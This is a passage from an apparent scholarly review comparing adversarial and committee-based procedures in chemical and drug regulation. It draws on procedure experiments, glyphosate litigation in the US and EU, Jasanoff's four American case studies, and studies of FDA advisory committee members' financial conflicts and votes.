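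However, the experiment does not show that adversarial procedure leads to the truth. Damaska pointed out in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* that the student judges never had to work out what had happened. They took the 50 statements as true and decided whether the conduct was lawful, which is more like listening to closing speeches than weighing evidence. There was also no correct verdict to compare theirs with, so the prejudiced students who convicted may have been right.

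Thibaut and Walker nevertheless claimed that adversarial procedure was better at establishing facts, as Crombag (2003) recounts in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*. Neither of these experiments supports so broad a claim, because the first measured the evidence that reached a judge and the second measured resistance to a prejudice the experimenters had planted.

### When one side hides a damaging fact

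In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, which first appeared in 2000, Block, Parker and colleagues (2010) used a dispute with a right answer so that they could measure accuracy. One party deserved to win, and the other knew a fact that would discredit its own case. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled all the evidence and a referee stayed silent until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

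When the deserving party knew nothing about the hidden fact, inquisitorial procedure revealed the fact more often and led to more accurate decisions. When that party had some clue about it, adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

An invented example shows why this might happen. Suppose a company has 20 study files on a pesticide, one of which records tumours in rats. An official running an inquiry has time to demand ten files, while a campaign group at a hearing can ask for two. If only the company knows about the tumours, the official finds the right file half the time and the group finds it one time in ten. If a former laboratory worker tells the group which study to ask for, the group finds it every time, while the official, who has not heard the tip, still finds it half the time.

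So the case for open contest depends heavily on disclosure. EFSA's register of studies gives outsiders the kind of clue that the deserving party had in the second situation, as does a leak or a rival's inside knowledge. Without such a clue, opponents can ask questions at a hearing but have little idea what to ask. The example also suggests that letting the official accept tips from outsiders would be an easy way to improve a committee system.

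In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) used data from the same experiments to test Shin's theory that a decision-maker can learn from silence when the decisive fact never comes out. In the earlier example of the manufacturer and the campaign group, the substance is harmful in three out of four cases where neither side proves anything, so Shin's arbitrator would rule against the manufacturer. The people in the experiment did not reason this way. Those who had heard two opposed parties tended to split the money equally between them, more so than those who had run their own inquiry. Block and Parker reported in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (2004) that inquisitorial decisions were more accurate when the fact stayed hidden.

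This weakens the strongest theoretical argument for adversarial procedure, because splitting the difference ignores the information in a party's silence. It might matter less where the law assigns the burden of proof in advance, as European pesticide law does, because officials then don't have to draw that inference.

Adversarial procedure has done better in other experiments. In 2008, Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins found that competition between two expert witnesses led both to tell the truth, which helped jurors trust them and decide correctly.

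### What contest costs

A more recent experiment, with 234 participants from a pool of students at universities in Lausanne, compared how the two procedures affected spending, settlement and care. One player was a doctor and the other a patient. The doctor could pay for extra care, which cut the chance of injuring the patient from 50 to 10 per cent. An injury cost the patient 100 points and led to a lawsuit over that sum. Both players spent points on the lawsuit, and the higher spender won, but the player in the right had a head start. This head start represented the judge's own investigation and was worth 20 points in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one.

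Players spent an average of 53 points each under the adversarial version and 41 under the inquisitorial one, so two adversarial opponents together spent 106 points fighting over 100. Theory had predicted that rational players would spend only 40 and 15. The students therefore spent more than predicted under both procedures, and the inquisitorial one reduced spending by about half as much as predicted. In rounds where players could first try to settle but failed, average spending rose to 75 points each under the adversarial procedure and 51 under the inquisitorial one.

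The threat of an expensive trial encouraged agreement. Players settled 51 per cent of adversarial disputes and 43.5 per cent of inquisitorial ones. When settlement was impossible, doctors took care 56 per cent of the time under the inquisitorial procedure and 45 per cent under the adversarial one. When settlement was possible, the figures were 57 and 50 per cent, a gap that could easily be chance. The overall difference in care was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how much care cost.

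Careful doctors also won more often under the inquisitorial version, but the design nearly guaranteed this by giving the judge a free investigation that always favoured the right side. The experiment does show that people overspend when spending decides the result, which fits the complaint that adversarial rulemaking favours whoever can pay.

### Which procedure people accept

The evidence that people think adversarial procedure is fair is much better than the evidence that it finds the truth. In one of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, as Diamond and Zeisel describe it, participants faced a charge of business espionage in an imaginary case. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and left the rest uninformed. Each participant then went through an adversarial or an inquisitorial trial that ended in a conviction or an acquittal. Both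 participants and observers preferred the adversarial trial.

Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also chose the adversarial procedure when offered several procedures, although the French and German students had grown up with a different legal system. Students who did not yet know which side of a dispute they would be on chose it too, which makes the preference harder to explain as self-interest.

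Another experiment tested the features of adversarial procedure separately. Participants were more satisfied if there were two lawyers instead of one, if their lawyer worked for them and not for the judge, and if they had chosen the lawyer themselves. Each feature increased satisfaction by about the same amount. Observers cared only that there were two lawyers. If the public resembles these observers, a regulator might gain acceptance just by having two people argue the matter, without letting the parties control the whole process.

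According to Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, Thibaut and Walker in 1978 recommended adversarial procedure for legal disputes, where they thought the aim was a just division between the parties, and inquisitorial procedure for purely scientific disputes, where they thought the aim was truth. People who cite Thibaut and Walker's experiments in favour of contesting an agency's science are therefore going against the pair's advice.

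Thibaut and Walker were writing after a long debate over a "science court", in which expert judges would settle disputed facts before politicians chose a policy. President Ford's administration backed the idea. At a public hearing in 1976, critics doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the politics, and some thought cross-examination would raise costs and obstruct the search for facts. The proposal faded after Ford left office. Regulatory science mixes fact and policy, so it would often not fit Thibaut and Walker's division either.

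*The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) reports two studies in which people expected adversarial procedure to produce more justice but less truth than inquisitorial procedure. Their opinion of adversarial procedure, but not of inquisitorial procedure, also depended heavily on who won. If an agency relies on adversarial procedure for its legitimacy, the losers of each rulemaking may therefore think the process was unfair.

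Three experiments that Sevier published in 2020 suggest that people's acceptance of a tribunal and its decision depends on whether the procedure suits the dispute. People thought that a murder case about who committed the crime was mainly about truth, and that a case about whether someone had behaved reasonably was mainly about justice. They were more willing to accept the tribunal and its decision when an inquisitorial procedure settled a factual dispute. Sevier asked about court cases, but a reasonable guess about regulation is that the public might accept a committee's answer on whether a chemical causes cancer, yet want a hearing on whether to ban it.

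### From students to regulators

The early North Carolina experiments and the Lausanne experiment mainly used students. Diamond and Zeisel wondered whether college students are less willing than other people to hand a decision to somebody else. Student volunteers also lack the subject knowledge, careers and industry contacts that toxicologists and civil servants have.

Some of the early experiments also exaggerated the procedures. Diamond and Zeisel complained that the inquisitorial judge learned about the case only by questioning the parties and stopped whenever he had heard enough. In real European trials, lawyers on both sides also suggest evidence and ask questions. Committees differ even more from the experimental procedure, because several members read the same file and argue about it. A comparison of one investigator with two advocates is therefore weak evidence about a panel of fifteen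 scientists, who might correct each other's prejudices or share them.

Like the formal models, most of the experiments had only two parties, and where experimenters measured accuracy, they had written the right answer themselves. The largest gap is that the experiments don't test the effect of who appoints the neutral party. Researchers assign the roles, so the investigator has no history with either side, whereas in government someone has to choose the experts. When Scott Pruitt barred holders of EPA grants from the agency's committees in 2017, he changed who sat on the committees but not their procedure. An experimenter could imitate this by letting one party pick the investigator and measuring how much of the inquisitorial advantage in uncovering hidden facts survived.

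## Case studies: carcinogens, glyphosate and four American disputes

Case studies follow regulatory disputes over years. Unlike most laboratory experiments, these disputes involve experts whom somebody has chosen and parties who stand to lose money. Some studies compare how several countries handled the same chemicals, and others compare different procedures within one country.

### Four countries, the same chemicals

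Brickman developed his contrast between America and Europe further in *Controlling Chemicals* (1985), written with Jasanoff and the political scientist Thomas Ilgen. The book compares how the United States, Britain, France and West Germany regulated chemicals in food, farming and workplaces, especially suspected carcinogens. All four were rich democracies that faced the same substances at about the same time and could read the same published studies. If science alone had decided the matter, they would have adopted similar policies for similar reasons.

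According to Jasanoff's later summary of the book's finding in *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality*, European governments gave carcinogens lower priority than American agencies did and did not build comparable programmes for testing them and assessing the risk. American agencies preferred numerical estimates of how many people would get cancer, while European officials mostly made a qualitative judgement on the evidence as a whole.

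But the book did not find that American controls were consistently stricter. American agencies spent far more time and money on each chemical, and faced far more argument, but often reached roughly the same result as the Europeans. This is some evidence in favour of committees, which seem to have given similar protection with less time, money and argument. However, European officials could read studies that American agencies had paid for and American opponents had challenged in detail, so some of the savings may have depended on having an American system to learn from.

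The comparison also includes only one adversarial country. The United States differs from the other three in its courts, party system, industries and attitude to government, and four cases cannot separate these influences. Jasanoff considers some simpler explanations. Economic interest works well for acid rain, where countries that produced the pollution were slower to act than those that received it. History helps to explain why Germans, with the Nazi era in mind, were unusually hostile to genetic engineering in the 1980s. She objects that such explanations require a new cause for each case. She prefers political culture, a country's lasting habits in dealing with public problems, but concedes that many scholars see it as whatever is left over when other explanations have failed.

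In her example of biotechnology, American officials asked whether each genetically engineered product was dangerous. The British worried about the process itself, because nobody understood it well enough, and many Germans also worried about giving the state power to reshape nature. The three countries were asking their experts different questions before any committee met or anyone went to court, so different answers do not prove that one procedure is stricter than another.

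### Vogel's reversal

A few years after *Controlling Chemicals*, the pattern it described began to change. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel compared American and European rules on health, safety and environmental risks over about five decades. Until around 1990 the American rules were usually stricter. Since then, where the two have differed, the European rules have more often been stricter. European governments were slow to restrict airborne lead and ozone-depleting chemicals, for instance, but later overtook the United States in cutting sulphur emissions. The EU's ban on antibiotics as growth promoters and its present limit on benzene also fit the later pattern.

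Vogel chose prominent disputes, which may not be typical. James Hammitt and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, listed nearly 3,000 risks, drew 100 at random and coded whether Europe or the United States regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average, they found no significant difference over the period and only a modest shift towards greater relative strictness in Europe after about 1990. For most risks, relative strictness did not change. Their method gives trivial and major risks equal weight, so their findings are compatible with Vogel's. The reversal seems to be real for the disputes that attracted public attention, and small or absent elsewhere.

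American procedure changed little around 1990. Public comment, open advisory committees and hard-look review were already well established, so they alone cannot explain why the United States stopped leading. Vogel's explanation is mostly political. In Europe, scandals such as BSE increased demand for protection and weakened trust in officials, while in the United States growing polarization between the parties made new protective laws hard to pass. Jasanoff's account of political culture also has trouble explaining such a sudden reversal, because political culture is long-lasting.

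Procedure may still matter in combination with politics. Adversarial procedure strengthens whoever has a good legal position and the money to use it. In the early 1970s this was often an environmental group, but after the *Benzene* ruling of 1980 it was more often an industry association. European procedure did change in 1987, when governments became able to adopt many common product standards by majority vote, so one reluctant country could no longer block them.

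The reversal shows at least that tough rules can emerge without open contest, because Europe became stricter without American-style litigation. It doesn't show which side was right about a particular chemical, since a stricter rule may be a response to a false alarm.

### Glyphosate: opposite findings on one chemical

Glyphosate is the most widely used weedkiller in the world, and Monsanto has sold it as Roundup since 1974. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC's working group of independent scientists found limited evidence that people who worked with glyphosate had higher rates of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and sufficient evidence that it caused cancer in animals.

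That November EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) decided in 2017, and again in 2022, that the evidence did not justify classifying it as a carcinogen. EPA agreed, calling glyphosate "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" (quoted in National Law Review's *SCOTUS*), and has never required a cancer warning on the label.

The disagreement probably has more to do with the choice of evidence than with the distinction between hazard and risk, which people often use to explain it. That distinction is only partly the reason. IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while regulators assess the risk at the doses people receive, but ECHA's classifications are also about hazard. On evidence, IARC uses only published data, whereas the regulators also relied on unpublished studies that the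 manufacturers had commissioned. IARC also considered weedkillers as sold, with other ingredients added, while EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself.

The agricultural economist Charles Benbrook (2019) compared the studies that EPA and IARC used to assess whether glyphosate damages genes. EPA relied mostly on unpublished company studies, 99 per cent of which found no damage, while IARC relied mostly on published studies, about 70 per cent of which found damage. Benbrook had been a paid expert for people suing Monsanto, but anyone can repeat his count. The count cannot show which set of studies is better. Company studies follow official guidelines and may be more uniform, and journals may prefer to publish positive results.

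Studies of people have not settled the question either. In 2018 researchers following more than 54,000 American pesticide users reported no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A year later Luoping Zhang and colleagues combined that study with several smaller ones and found a risk about 41 per cent higher among the most heavily exposed. Roughly 2 in 100 Americans get this cancer at some point, so that increase would mean about eight extra cases per 1,000 heavy users. This would be a serious risk for farm workers, but it would not apply to people exposed only to traces in food. If the 2018 study is right, there may be no extra cases even among heavy users.

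EFSA and EPA reached the same conclusion through very different procedures, using much the same company data. IARC, which like EFSA uses expert groups that deliberate, reached the opposite conclusion from a different set of studies. For glyphosate, the choice of evidence seems to have mattered more than the method of debate.

### Who saw the studies

When glyphosate's European approval came up for renewal, Germany was the rapporteur, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment wrote the health assessment. In 2019 the plagiarism researcher Stefan Weber and the biochemist Helmut Burtscher examined the text for a group of members of the European Parliament. They found that the institute had copied about half of its chapters on published health studies from the manufacturers' application, including the manufacturers' opinions on how reliable other scientists' work was. The institute replied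 that it had checked these passages and kept the ones it agreed with, and that this was normal practice. Even if it did, readers could not tell which judgements came from officials and which from the companies, and informational capture can take this form.

Outsiders also struggled to see the company studies. EFSA refused to release parts of them until several applicants, including four members of the European Parliament, went to court. In March 2019 the General Court ruled for the applicants, holding that the public interest in information about emissions into the environment outweighed the companies' commercial interests. The Transparency Regulation followed a few months later.

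Axel Mie and Christina Rudén (2023), toxicology researchers in Stockholm, looked at 35 studies that companies had submitted to EPA on how pesticides affect the developing brain. The companies had not given nine of them to the European authorities. One of the nine concerned glyphosate-trimesium, a form of glyphosate that Syngenta had once sold. Syngenta answered that European rules had not required it to submit the study. Mie and Rudén discovered this by comparing the two regulators' files, which is a practical advantage of having more than one regulator.

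In the United States, lawsuits brought the most damaging documents to light. Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and from 2017 courts made public many of Monsanto's internal emails. In one, a company scientist proposed that Monsanto write parts of a new safety review for outside experts to sign, and recalled that it had handled an earlier paper that way. That paper, a review from 2000, had found Roundup safe for people, and others had cited it for years. The journal did not retract it until December 2025. Mother Jones' *It just got harder to sue over glyphosate* (2026) reports that the editor retracted it because it had not disclosed Monsanto's role in writing it.

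Regulators in both systems had missed the hidden authorship for 17 years. Opponents found it because they had a legal right to the company's files. This seems consistent with Block and Parker's experiments, since the plaintiffs' lawyers already suspected what to look for. But hidden authorship does not make a paper's data wrong, and the emails do not show that glyphosate causes cancer. The opponents also had their own interests. Christopher Portier, a statistician who advised IARC's working group, soon afterwards became a paid consultant to law firms suing Monsanto.

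### Glyphosate in the American courts

Campaign groups also sued EPA directly. In 2016 the agency had asked an outside scientific panel to review its cancer assessment, and some members objected that EPA had not followed its own guidelines for weighing evidence. EPA kept its conclusion and repeated it in a January 2020 decision. In June 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the health part of that decision, finding that EPA's reasoning was inconsistent with its guidelines and with its own account of the lymphoma studies. The panel's criticism did not bind EPA, but it helped opponents once they could present it in court.

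Glyphosate stayed on the market after the ruling, and EPA did not change its position. According to *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement* (2026), an article by Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that represents chemical companies, the agency is still updating its assessment to include newer studies.

People with cancer sued Monsanto under state law, most of them arguing that the company should have warned them. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) reports that a dozen juries found that Roundup had caused a plaintiff's cancer. Monsanto, which the German company Bayer bought in 2018, settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion, and about 65,000 more were pending in state courts in mid-2026. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to review a $25 million verdict, which left open whether EPA's approval of a label protected the manufacturer.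 Capital Press' *Supreme Court won't review lawsuit over pesticide cancer risk labeling* described the industry's alarm.

The Supreme Court decided *Monsanto v. Durnell* on 25 June 2026. A Missouri jury had awarded $1.25 million to John Durnell, who had used Roundup for two decades before he fell ill. Federal law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The justices held, by seven votes to two, that a jury imposes such a requirement when it punishes a company for leaving out a warning, because the company must use the label EPA has approved. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that federal and state law demand the same thing, an adequate warning, and that EPA's approval is only a judgement that a label meets this standard, which may be mistaken.

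The dispute was about one clause of one statute and about who may overrule an agency's experts. KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man* (2026) quotes Monsanto's lawyer telling the justices, "You shouldn't let a single Missouri jury second-guess that judgment." The objection has some merit, because a jury decides about one patient after a few weeks of hearing experts whom the two sides chose and paid. A dozen such verdicts are poor evidence on whether glyphosate causes lymphoma. The stronger argument for letting juries hear these cases is that the threat of a trial made the company open its files.

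Plaintiffs can still use other legal arguments, such as negligence or defective design. According to Bergeson & Campbell, the jury in the first trial after *Durnell* unanimously rejected such arguments. On 20 November 2026 a Missouri judge approved a settlement under which Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades, with average payments from $10,000 to $165,000 depending on a person's exposure, age and illness. Lieb (2026) notes in *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* that *Durnell* had made plaintiffs who held out much more likely to get nothing. Bayer denies that Roundup causes cancer, and opponents of the settlement may still appeal.

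### Glyphosate in the European courts

The EU first approved glyphosate in 2002 and renewed the approval in 2017 and again in 2023, until 2033. The approval was still in force in late 2026. Most of the legal challenges have come from campaign groups, and they have concerned procedure much more than cancer.

In November 2025 the General Court ruled for Aurelia Stiftung, a German foundation that works to protect bees. The Commission had automatically extended an earlier approval of glyphosate because the new assessment was late. The court held that the Commission may extend an approval only in justified exceptional cases, after checking whether the manufacturer contributed to the delay. In a press release of 16 September 2026, *Glyphosat*, the foundation announced a second lawsuit because the Commission had still not made a new decision. Little is at stake in practice, because the 2023 renewal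 has already replaced the extension.

A direct legal challenge to the scientific basis of the renewal failed on 4 November 2026. Antidote Europe, a group that opposes animal testing, had asked the Commission to review its decision, citing IARC's classification as evidence of cancer risk. The Commission replied that EFSA and ECHA disagreed with IARC. When the group sued, the General Court could examine only the Commission's refusal to reconsider, not the approval itself, and the group could not add evidence that it had left out of its original request. Because of these limits, nobody in court had to explain why EFSA's reading of the evidence was better than IARC's. European Law Blog's *A Toxic Relationship?* argues that the limits make the review procedure ineffective. *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026), from the French group Agir pour l'Environnement, shows that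 the group was still waiting at the end of October for a ruling on its own challenge to the renewal, which the judges had heard in April.

The next change may come from European legislators, who are considering pesticide approvals with no expiry date. The European Parliament has postponed its vote until 2027 (Boursorama, *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027*, 2026). In November, 52 scientific and medical societies from 16 countries warned of the health risks and called for an independent assessment. Renewal dates are very important in a committee system because they require experts to review a substance again even if nobody has sued.

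### The science court

Comparing procedures within one country removes some of the differences between nations. American agencies have tried several ways of using outside scientists. The proposal most like a trial was the science court, which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz put forward in 1967 and a presidential task force worked out in detail in 1976. Each side in a dispute would appoint a case manager to present its position as factual statements, which the other side could accept or challenge. Scientists from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the result, would act as judges, listen to the two sides cross-examine each other and publish their findings on the contested statements.

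The government never held such a trial, but some agencies' procedures came close, and Jasanoff used them to examine whether the idea was sound. She sorted procedures by who first assesses the risk, outside scientists or the agency's own staff, and by whether the process for settling the evidence is informal, like a legislature's, or resembles a trial. Her four cases, all from the late 1970s and the 1980s, fit into this grid as follows.

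| | Informal process | Trial-like process |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scientists assess the risk first | Sulphites | Aspartame |
| Agency staff assess the risk first | Ozone (second review) | Alar |

A procedure in the bottom right corner is closest to a science court, because the agency presents a finished assessment and the scientists judge it.

### Sulphites and aspartame

Restaurants used sulphites to keep salads and cut vegetables from turning brown. Doctors had reported severe allergic reactions to them, some fatal. The FDA asked a federation of biological societies to review the reports, and the federation appointed a panel. In its draft, the panel recommended warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, food companies and researchers, it still considered sulphites safe for most people but no longer thought labels would protect those sensitive to them. It advised the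 FDA to ban some uses, above all on fresh produce in salad bars, and the FDA did so. Jasanoff counts this as a success. The panel had considered whom to protect and at what cost, as well as the medical facts, and the ban met no serious opposition.

When opponents objected to the approval of the artificial sweetener aspartame, the FDA set up a Public Board of Inquiry. Its three scientists heard testimony from other scientists, without questioning by lawyers. The board was good at finding out where the witnesses disagreed, and in 1980 it concluded that the manufacturer should do more tests on whether aspartame caused brain tumours. The FDA overruled the board the next year and approved the sweetener for some uses without waiting for the tests.

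Nobody was very satisfied with the board. Critics suspected its members of bias towards their own disciplines and institutions, and lawyers complained that its decision did not cite the evidence in the record. Jasanoff thinks the board kept itself too separate from the policy decision to be of much use to the people making it. She adds that the FDA may have got through the episode fairly easily because it felt free to ignore the board.

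Scientists continued to study whether aspartame causes cancer after the procedure ended. In 2023 IARC classified it as "possibly carcinogenic", a weaker category than glyphosate's, while another World Health Organization expert committee kept the existing limit for safe consumption.

### Ozone and Alar

In the late 1970s EPA reviewed its limit on ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Its official scientific advisory committee criticised the data and arguments behind the proposed standard. EPA then took advice from another group, led by Carl Shy, a scientist known to favour strong health protection. The agency claimed that the meaning of an "adverse health effect" was a policy matter, which it could decide without the official committee.

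The American Petroleum Institute sued, and in *API v. Costle* (1981) a federal appeals court upheld the standard. The court avoided deciding whether the Shy group had broken the law on advisory committees, because EPA had not followed the group's recommendations. It called EPA's failure to consult the official committee properly a serious mistake, but held that this did not by itself invalidate a standard with enough other support.

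EPA handled its next review differently. The official committee discussed the evidence with staff at least twice, once over the summary of the science and once over the reasons for the proposed standard. EPA also let members discuss the definition of an adverse effect and the method of estimating risk. The committee eventually supported the method that had troubled its predecessor. Jasanoff attributes this partly to the less hostile setting, though she notes that EPA had also improved the method considerably by then.

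Despite agreement with the committee, EPA did not finish this review until 1993, after the American Lung Association had sued over the delay. It left the standard unchanged, then adopted a stricter one in 1997.

Alar was the trade name of daminozide, a chemical that apple growers used to keep fruit on the tree. In the mid-1980s EPA's pesticide staff concluded from animal tests that Alar and one of its breakdown products posed a significant cancer risk, and that EPA should take Alar off the market promptly. The outside Scientific Advisory Panel judged all of these tests too flawed for calculating a risk. EPA felt it could not go ahead, so it asked the manufacturer, Uniroyal, for new studies. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the existing evidence was good enough. In *Nader v. EPA* (1988) an appeals court dismissed their case because they had not raised their objections with the agency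 in time.

Uniroyal's own tests then appeared to confirm that the substance caused cancer. In early 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, published its estimate of the danger to children, and parents stopped buying apples. The group relied partly on studies the panel had rejected, and its estimate was several times higher than EPA's. Uniroyal withdrew Alar from the market that year. Jasanoff argues that the panel in effect took over EPA's policy decision while seeming to side with the company, and that the public therefore came to trust a campaign group instead of the panel.

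### The case for negotiation

Jasanoff concludes that the science court is the wrong model. Regulatory questions mix fact and policy, so most of the troublesome ones have no single correct answer for a judge to find. Confrontation also hardens people's positions and narrows the range of views, while negotiation would bring their positions closer.

Her practical advice is mostly about timing and membership. The later an agency consults its advisers, the more their views will have diverged. She would like them to meet several times, as in the second ozone review, but admits that this costs too much for most programmes. Outside scientists could instead make the first assessment, but this is realistic only for fairly narrow questions. She would choose members with a range of scientific and philosophical positions, without giving interest groups formal seats. This relies heavily on the honesty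 of the officials who choose the members.

She still sees a role for judges. She thinks they should rarely intervene when a committee has already forced the agency to examine its evidence closely, but should look hard at cases where the agency and its advisers disagree. Committee advice also cannot override a statute. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the FDA had consulted a panel to support its view that certain colourings posed a negligible cancer risk. An appeals court held that this was irrelevant, because Congress had banned any colouring that caused cancer in animals.

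### Do the four cases support it?

Of the four procedures, Jasanoff approves of the two that were negotiated and not the two that were court-like. Four cases are weak evidence for her theory, since two successes and two failures distributed at random would match it one time in six.

The cases also differ in ways that have nothing to do with procedure.

| Case | Danger in dispute | Main evidence | How Jasanoff judged the result |
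|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphites | Severe allergic reactions | Reports on patients | Success: little opposition to the ban |
| Aspartame | Brain tumours | Tests on animals | Little help: the FDA overrode the board |
| Ozone, second review | Harm to breathing | Studies of people | Success: the committee backed EPA |
| Alar | Cancer | Tests on animals | Failure: the public believed a campaign group |

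The two successes concerned effects that doctors or researchers could observe in people within minutes or hours, while the two disappointments concerned cancers that would appear decades later, if at all, and that scientists had to predict from animals. People probably agree more easily about effects they can observe directly, whatever the procedure, and this explanation fits the four cases as well as hers does.

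She also judges success by a standard that shifts from case to case, mostly by whether people accepted the result, which is a poor guide to whether it was right. Even the sulphite dispute did not stay fully settled. When the FDA later tried to extend its ban to fresh potatoes, the industry sued, and a judge annulled the rule in 1990 on procedural grounds.

Alar can support the opposite conclusion. EPA's staff saw a danger, a scientific committee stopped them from acting on it, and new tests then suggested that the staff had been right to worry. Without outside pressure, Alar might have stayed on sale longer. The committee may have been right that the early tests were bad, but its request for better studies meant that children went on eating treated apples for several more years. A defender of committees could reply that the campaign group exaggerated the risk and frightened people away from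 a healthy food. Both points are fair, so how one judges the case depends largely on how bad one thinks each mistake was.

It is also doubtful that Alar was much of a contest. The panel heard from EPA and the manufacturer, while the environmental groups lost their lawsuit without a ruling on the evidence. One could just as well blame the outcome on the absence of one side, since the formal models predict that adversarial procedure does badly in that situation.

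### Mechanisms and causes

Case studies are most useful when they follow a single decision closely enough to show what changed it. The sulphite panel wrote one recommendation, held a public meeting and then wrote a different one. Its membership had not changed, so what members heard at the meeting is the most likely reason for the revision. This is good evidence that a scientific committee can learn something useful from outsiders, and an experiment with students could not have provided it. The Monsanto emails show that a lawsuit can uncover a hidden author whom several expert bodies had missed. The first ozone review shows how an agency that dislikes its advisers' opinion can look for other advisers.

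Testing whether the procedure caused a result requires comparing cases that differ in little else. The second ozone review comes fairly close, since the agency and the pollutant were the same as before, but EPA had better methods by then. Glyphosate also comes close, because several expert bodies assessed it within about two years, but they asked partly different questions and read different studies.

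Agencies also choose a procedure knowing how disputed the question is. The FDA gave aspartame a formal board of inquiry because opponents had objected to its approval. Court-like procedures therefore tend to get the harder and more contentious cases, and would look worse than negotiation even if the two worked equally well. A fair test would compare many similar questions assigned to each procedure for reasons unrelated to how controversial they were, and regulators have had little reason to arrange that.

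## Statistical studies of committee members' interests and votes

The FDA's drug advisory committees come closer than most expert bodies to providing the many similar cases that a fair test needs. They often consider one company's application to sell a drug, and the transcripts record each member's vote and at least some of the members' financial ties. Researchers can therefore compare members with and without ties who heard the same presentations on the same day. European committees leave no comparable record, so nearly all of this evidence is American.

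### Do members with ties vote differently?

In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings held by 16 FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over its disclosure rules. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one voting participant declared a financial tie, most often consulting work or shares. The FDA excluded committee members for a conflict only about 1 per cent of the time.

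Seventy-six meetings had a yes-or-no vote on a particular product. For those where the vote was split and at least one member had a financial tie, Lurie and colleagues compared the votes of members with and without ties within each meeting, then pooled the results. Members with any tie voted for the drug 1.10 times as often as the others (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). For example, if 60 per cent of members without ties voted yes, about 66 per cent of members with ties would too.

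The link was stronger, at 1.20, for members with ties to a competitor, even though one might expect them to vote against the drug. Members with ties to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, voted yes less often, with an estimate of 0.74. But that estimate came from only 11 meetings, and the true figure could have been anywhere between 0.39 and 1.39.

The FDA replied that members who consult for a rival company help that company by voting no, so members with ties seemed to be voting against their own interests. It then paid a research firm to repeat the analysis with more data. In *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (2009), Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues analysed 172 votes from 2001 to early 2008, on medical devices and biological products as well as drugs. They found no evidence that a financial tie made members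 more likely to vote in favour of that interest.

The FDA's definition follows the usual legal idea of conflict, but it is too narrow for studying capture. Someone who earns money from several drug companies may come to see new drugs much as the industry does, whoever makes them. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie of any kind might indicate a favourable view of industry. A competitor that is developing a similar drug may also gain when a committee accepts weak evidence, so it doesn't always want a rejection.

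*What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* (Golec and Vernon, 2009) measured how share prices moved around 24 committee meetings in 2006 to estimate how much money was at stake. Meetings on general topics had no detectable effect on prices, and meetings on particular products had mostly weak effects, which suggests that a member with a few shares had little to gain from a vote. The results for particular products come from only 12 companies, and Vernon had funding from the FDA. A consultant may also care more about future contracts than about the share price.

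### Why no outcome changed

Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the members with ties. The count became less favourable to the drug at 31 of the 43 meetings where this was possible and more favourable at eight, but the majority never changed sides. This offers limited reassurance, because one vote seldom decides a meeting.

Suppose a committee has 11 voters, one of whom has a tie, and each of the other ten has an independent 60 per cent chance of voting yes. The ten split evenly about one time in five, and the eleventh vote matters only when they do. If the tie raises that member's chance of voting yes from 60 to 66 per cent, it changes the result at about one meeting in 80. Bias could change results more often on committees with several such members, but real votes are also more lopsided than in this example, and 34 of the 76 were unanimous. With 43 meetings, a modest bias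 could easily have left every outcome unchanged.

A committee meeting in 2005 on the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors, held just after the period of the study, went differently. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from at least one of the manufacturers cast 93 per cent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 per cent among advisers without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

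### Which ties matter

The largest of these voting studies is Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014). It covers 1,379 members who cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at drug meetings from 1997 to 2011. Pham-Kanter separated members whose only ties were to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors.

The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds of a yes vote among members with a tie by the odds among members without one. The odds are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote. The last column below converts the ratios into percentages, assuming, for illustration, that members without ties vote yes 60 per cent of the time.

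| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (could easily be chance) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

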